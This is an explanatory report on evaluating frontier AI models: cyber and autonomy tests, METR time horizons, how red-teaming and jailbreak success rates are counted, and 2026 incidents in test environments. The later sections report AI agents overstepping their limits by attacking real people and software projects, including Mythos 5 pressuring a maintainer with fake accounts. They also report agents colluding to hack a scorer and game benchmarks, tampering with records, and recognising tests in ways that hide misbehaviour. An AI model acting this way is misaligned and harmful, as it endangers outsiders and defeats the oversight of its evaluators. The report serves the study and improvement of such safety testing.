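Real attackers have to complete many steps, and one failure can stop them. If a model has an 80% chance at each of nine steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all nine is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. AISI tests multi-step attacks on cyber ranges, which are networks of computers built to resemble a target. One range has nine flags that together make up a single attack. AISI's published results cover the first three flags. Models increasingly captured the easiest of these but rarely captured the other two. AISI scored each flag separately, so the results don't measure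 how often a model could get through the whole network.

Anthropic's cyber tests rely more on real software. Its report on Mythos 5.1 names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source code, and Firefox 147 is a version of the web browser. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the company's published cyber tests, so these tests could still show a difference between two recent models.

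### Autonomy and the time horizon

Tests of autonomy mostly use software work because a computer can check the result. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

AISI also tests skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. In early 2023, the best model's success rate on 11 of these tests was under 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates over 60%. Models did better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thinks models are unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world.

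METR developed the best-known measure of autonomy, the time horizon, and reports the length of human task that a model completes at success rates of 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

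P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon solves 2-hour tasks about 50% of the time on average, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human participants also have no background knowledge of the task, like people who are new to a project.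 Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

Critics have checked how far METR's results depend on its assumptions. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

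The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in them might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

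There is more doubt about whether horizons carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of direct METR measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Real assignments may also be vague or impossible, which lowers success rates for people as well as models. But such errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, and METR also found that its agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

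*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works, gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Saturated tests and what replaced them

The organisations named so far rely on quite different evidence. The table gives examples of what each has used, not full lists.

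| Organisation | Biology and chemistry | Cyber, autonomy and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Virology questions, expert red teaming, uplift trials and timed exercises | Attacks on real software; AI research tasks run by METR |
| UK AISI | Question sets, graded protocols, troubleshooting and trials with beginners | Hacking challenges, cyber ranges, software tasks and self-replication tasks |
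| Google | Experts' judgements of an earlier Gemini model's answers to 50 hostile questions | Length of task completed in the company's own work |
| OpenAI | Tests of whether a model gives novices meaningful help | Length of task completed in the company's own work |

Several of the older tests no longer distinguish between the strongest models. A test can still be useful for comparing models after they outscore human experts, since a score of 61% on AISI's biology questions, for example, leaves room for a better model to score higher. But comparison with the experts no longer helps decide whether a model is dangerous, because every leading model beats them.

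METR's task suite became saturated. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

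The new tasks soon stopped giving reliable measurements of the most capable models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the model's estimate by 40%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had the same problem with its cyber tasks once it removed the token cap.

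Longer tasks are one replacement. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers marked them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

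METR now also uses a few demanding research tasks instead of relying on a single time horizon. It gave Mythos 5.1 an open-ended project with a written report, a test of conceptual argument, and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.2's strong result in the contest was one of METR's main reasons for judging it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that software can check. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

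Evaluators can also study what happens inside a company instead of setting test tasks. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in a separate assessment published in early November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Such an estimate bears more directly on the danger than any software puzzle, but it is much harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence.

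## How red teaming works and how its results are counted

Most red teaming of frontier models measures how hard it is to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, whereas capability evaluations measure what the model can do. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Red teams also look for ways to hijack an AI agent so that it serves an attacker instead of its user.

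### The stages of an exercise

A red team begins with a threat model, a description of the attacker's aims, knowledge and resources. In summer 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tested seven models from four companies against a low-effort attacker. This attacker used the ordinary paid connection for software developers and combined known methods without adapting them to the model's answers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI assembled 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Outside experts reviewed half of them, partly to check that each had little legitimate use.

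Some red teams get much deeper access. When AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, the company provided unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also turned off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers don't have these advantages, so AISI could find flaws that attackers would probably miss. Deep access helps a team repair safeguards, but it makes the red team's success rate a poor estimate of how often criminals get through.

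The team also needs a limit on time or money. If the testers stop after five hours, a safeguard that would have failed in the sixth counts as unbroken. AISI reports the hours of expert work that a jailbreak took, while FAR.AI estimates the attacker's costs in dollars. Those estimates depend heavily on how they are calculated. For the cyber safeguards of Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an average of $24 spent per jailbreak found. The technical report puts the cost at $206 for an attacker who needs one reliable jailbreak and screens candidates cheaply, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The models ranked in the same order under each method.

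Testers then have to judge the model's answers. FAR.AI used a language model to score whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content that the team had listed in advance. The team called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemistry. To save money, they first tried each combination of methods on 8 requests per field. They ran those that worked on at least half of the 8 on 24 more, and only those that also passed this second round on all 72. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, so a "success" means that the model gave specific, relevant instructions, which could be wrong.

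The developer then fixes the flaws. In July 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI's work on biological safeguards took longer and led to more than a dozen reports. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI changed product settings, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters before AISI attacked again.

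Repeating only the old attacks can show that they no longer work, but a small variation might still succeed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any of the model's training data. Such prompts better test whether the repairs extend to unfamiliar attacks.

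### Who does the attacking

Experts in biology or chemistry can tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, but they may have no special skill at defeating safeguards. Helpful-only models, like those Anthropic gave its outside scientists, therefore suit them well. In-house teams know how the safeguards work and can start long before release. Companies often use both groups alongside hired outsiders. For example, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025.

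Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red both to test its models and to generate examples for training them. Government testers also use automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff using a custom program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a request, until it complied. AISI and CAISI contribute national security expertise, and they can test unreleased safeguards when a company agrees.

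Public competitions draw on a wider range of people. Gray Swan, a company that runs them, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests, and AISI has worked with Gray Swan on a contest of its own. Some developers also pay outsiders bounties for reporting ways around the safeguards. Contests and bounties can produce ideas that a small team would miss. But the organisers have little control over how hard people try or which weaknesses they look for, so a month with few reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong.

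FAR.AI's test shows how much red-teaming results depend on the attacker's skill. The team ran 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of methods and 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose from the same pool. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46.2%. The requests, judge and models were the same for both sets, so a tester could have reported either rate for the same safeguards.

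### What an attack success rate counts

Like a capability score, an attack success rate can measure either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two laboratories with equally strong safeguards could therefore report rates of 1% and 63%.

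In the position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of models and attack methods fail for reasons like this. They liken the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Adding patients would not make that comparison fair. They argue that comparing attack success rates is justified when two conditions are both met. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its quantity ("measurement validity").

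Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported 89% success for a new attack method and 31% for an older one against the same Llama 2 model. The older method got one response per request, while the new one got 392 and submitted the best. With a 1% chance of success per response, 392 responses would give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the study could not show that the new method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated unaltered requests 50 times each on a smaller Llama 2 model and got at least one success on 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also over about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as a success, but much of the elaborate methods' apparent advantage may have come from the number of tries.

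Measurement can also fail because the "forbidden" requests are harmless. One widely used set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the set's ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

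The judge can distort a comparison too, even if it is equally accurate on both models. Let a be the true success rate, c the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured rate = c × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose 50% of attacks succeed on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of the attempts on each model correctly. On the first model, the judge counts 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the true rates are the same.

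Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 600 answers. It counted 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% in biology. If those overall error rates applied evenly to every request, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% measured rate that FAR.AI required. The reported number of universal jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The judge's miss rates were similar for Grok and Gemini. The sample had no real successes against the Claude and GPT models, so the team could not measure the judge's miss rate for them.

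Separate red-teaming exercises can produce very different results for the same model, as they did for GPT-5.4. In a study of 15 models by the technology company Cisco, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in a single message and 24.68% over a longer conversation. In September 2026, a live table from the security firm 0DIN showed a success rate of 36%, or 492 successes in 1,385 probes. The single-message result was close to the best in Cisco's study, while 0DIN's table ranked the model as the riskiest. Both results could be right, because the attacks and the counting methods differed. Readers also can't convert single-message rates into longer-conversation rates with a fixed correction, since the rate rose in longer conversations for GPT-5.4 but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models in Cisco's study.

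Comparisons within one exercise are much more reliable, especially if the testers state the number of tries. Gray Swan estimated that, given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that applies the same criteria to a system before and during an attack.

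Even a shared set of attacks can favour one model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI explains in its system card that it used automated attackers to write its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat GPT models, so it expected older GPT models to score lower. If the cyber tests came from the same process, some of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose the attacks.

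### When nobody gets through

Even if every red-team attempt fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so testers who see no successes can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A safeguard that stopped all 300 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, in which case about 63% of attackers who each try 100 times would succeed at least once.

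The rule holds only if the judge recognises every success. If the judge missed 23.6% of them, the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 1.3%. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the 1,000 random combinations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share that work. The pool contained more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work without contradicting the result. FAR.AI used the same rule to estimate that an attacker using its tools would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if any exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* rightly warns that these results don't certify that a model is safe. But its claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field conflicts with the technical report, which counted jailbreaks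 that worked in at least one field and found none for that model in biology.

Different attackers can get very different results from the same model. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. Earlier in 2026, AISI's experts had found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star reports that AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI may have repaired the flaw before FAR.AI's test, but a skilled team that adapts its attacks could also have found a jailbreak that a fixed set of combinations would miss.

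### The dispute over "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (January 2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed research and real red-teaming exercises. They found little agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to do it or what should follow from the results. They considered it useful but argued that presenting it as an answer to every AI risk came close to security theater, a display of protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

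Some of these complaints still apply. Vaccaro and colleagues object that exercises often stop as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a person could use it. Companies also publish short summaries of results that outsiders can't reproduce, and their exercises rarely measure uplift.

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that red teaming can't find all the gaps left by training models on human preferences, which are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Even a simple computer program has too many possible paths to test each one, and predicting the untested paths from the tested ones requires assumptions. The same is true of a language model's responses. The paper concludes that because these tools can't provide the guarantees people want, companies use routines and public statements to make their safety claims acceptable. It calls this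 "securitization", a term from the study of how institutions gain the authority to declare something a threat or declare it safe. In the paper's view, securitization supports commercial development, while the public has little say in what counts as safe.

Spelda and Stritecky's argument is strong against any company that offers a completed red-teaming exercise as a guarantee. But red teaming may still reduce risk, since a safeguard can become much harder to beat without becoming unbeatable. They themselves cite some evidence that filters make jailbreaks harder.

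Some attacks now take much longer, though AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. With one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers on biological misuse. Getting such answers from another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended fields. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, credits the gains to investment in safeguards. Data from AISI's contest with Gray Swan fit that explanation, because a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

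Flaws that developers fixed after a report are more direct evidence that red teaming is more than display. CAISI's discovery led to a repair within a day, and AISI judged that OpenAI's biological safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of their work together. FAR.AI also told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would, without any jailbreak, try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that later models made far fewer attempts, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases, though other changes to the models could explain part of that drop.

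Testers can still find new jailbreaks after a company fixes the known ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved its defences against universal jailbreaks that automated red teaming had found. Testers then found another universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that could break the best-defended systems. Companies therefore have to keep testing after release, and people who find flaws need a way to report them. AI Frontiers describes uneven reporting channels and non-disclosure agreements that hinder reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith.

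## Models that recognise tests or break out of them

A safety test is of little use if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises that it is being tested. A test can also cause harm if the model's actions affect people outside it. Both problems became serious in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed cyber tests in which AI agents had attacked real targets.

### Recognising a test

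Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms that distort results in opposite directions. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. A model that recognises an alignment test, which checks whether it acts as intended and respects the limits on its task, may behave unusually well, so the test understates the danger.

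Researchers can look for awareness of testing in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or ask the model afterwards what the task was for. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Neither figure reliably measures awareness during the task, because written reasoning may leave things out and the question may prompt the model to consider that it was being tested. Written reasoning may also become less useful as models advance, and in a May 2026 report, AISI examined how oversight could deteriorate.

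Good behaviour is hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the runs in which it does not recognise the test, and never in the others. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 3% of all runs (10% × 30%). They could try to correct for this by counting only the runs in which the model's reasoning did not mention a test. But if the reasoning mentions one in only 60% of runs, the corrected estimate will be 7.5% (3% ÷ 40%), a quarter of the true 30%.

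### AISI's incident with Claude Mythos 5

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on two of its simulated networks, or cyber ranges. It gave the models internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs.

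The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

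Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The overall rate of 10 in 122 runs (about 8%) therefore understates the problem for Mythos 5.

AISI had left the internet open, so the agents didn't need to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from an institution's other computers, and none of them did. Nobody was watching the runs with purpose-built tools. General security monitoring raised the alert three days after the behaviour began, and AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

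The task also had faults. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs with the necessary instructions, so the faulty prompt only partly explains this behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

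### Changing the evidence about what was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas" who were part of the exercise. If it attacked because it thought they weren't real, better evidence that they were should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing the model's record of its own work. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's work into a summary, which the agent then uses to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so it couldn't affect anyone. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt a real person.

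After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The edits changed its answers about the attack far more than its behaviour. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples, though an instruction in a summary may carry less weight than one from a user. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. How often the models' answers and behaviour conflicted depended on the wording of the question.

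In another incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a test. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in a separate incident, was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

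These results led Anthropic to withdraw its July explanation that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought the reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

### Why the newest models are hard to judge

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and the main reason it gave when it held back.

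| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Harmful or outside the task |
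| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

OpenAI's newer models attacked more often, but they also stated more often that their tool results were fabricated, so some of the increase may come from models treating the exercise as harmless. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less often but were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that stops mainly because of practical obstacles might attack when there are fewer.

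Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it was attacking them. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognised that it was in an alignment test, since it may have behaved well only for that reason.

### The attack on Hugging Face

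OpenAI's incident was earlier and involved far more agents. On July 8, the company launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit specified flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents gained the ability to run code on its servers on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

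The trouble began because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some flaws that nobody could exploit. Agents given those tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful to the group, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

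The test environment had two flaws. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared an internal service for installing software, which did not keep its users' activity separate. The scorer would also have passed an agent that submitted a correct answer without doing the hacking, which would have inflated the capability score even if the agent had never touched an outside system.

METR found evidence of tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so it could not trust every record. All the tampering it found was small-scale, though it may have missed more sophisticated cases. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, so METR's findings explain much about the behaviour of the agents under investigation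 but do not show whether the company's new precautions work.

### What testers have changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

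Anthropic has isolated its test environments more strictly and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now also include a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that can't be solved within the permitted limits. Its earlier tests had not shown that Mythos 5 might behave so badly. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

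AISI and Anthropic have both searched old transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI had scanned about 40,000 by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 and disclosed three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Few evaluators could afford a search of that size. Even METR's six days of work at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

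The arrangements for independent review also differ. METR's work at OpenAI covered seven agreed questions about a period of less than three weeks. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is giving METR the transcripts of its own incident for another review.

Institutions also get very different results when they try to reproduce the behaviour. In Anthropic's replication of a hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% each. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rates were 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Both institutions found Mythos 5 to be the worst, but their results differ widely on how much the newer models have improved. They used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the gap does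 not show that either made a mistake, but it does mean that neither set of rates is a good estimate of how often the newer models would attack in real use.

It is difficult to make tests both realistic and safe. Open internet access makes a test more realistic but exposes outsiders to the agents. A simulated internet avoids that risk but gives models more signs that they are being tested. In April, UK AISI reported that even in a closed sandbox, an agent had identified the institute by name despite its initial countermeasures. AISI later left GPT-6 Astra out of its reconstruction of the July attack because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. The institute is now trying to make its simulations more realistic.

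## What happened when several institutions ran the same test

In joint exercises, several institutes test the same models on the same tasks, whereas Anthropic and AISI ran separate tests of Claude Opus 5. Results can still differ because of the test set-up, the language and culture of the tasks, or the judge that marks the answers.

### The first trial

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public benchmarks, covering school mathematics, questions about a supplied text, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that the first two were probably saturated. The institutes used them anyway because they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. Their technical staff met weekly,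 and each team recorded its choices.

The institutes all tested the same model with the same questions, but minor differences in method and in how the model was optimised could affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. For the next exercise, the institutes agreed on all the prompts for their cyber tests before they started, which made the review faster, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

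### Ten languages and one set-up

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the International Network summarised in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The main part tested the safeguards of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Each full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

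Singapore ran the tests in every language with the same software and judge model. People at the participating institutes then marked the answers in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of the English ones.

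The languages differed much more on particular risks than they did on average. Japan's institute found that attacks with hidden or conflicting instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Applying a single correction to all non-English results would therefore be wrong for some risks.

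The judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers, but on at most 5% of answers in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning but still supplied harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

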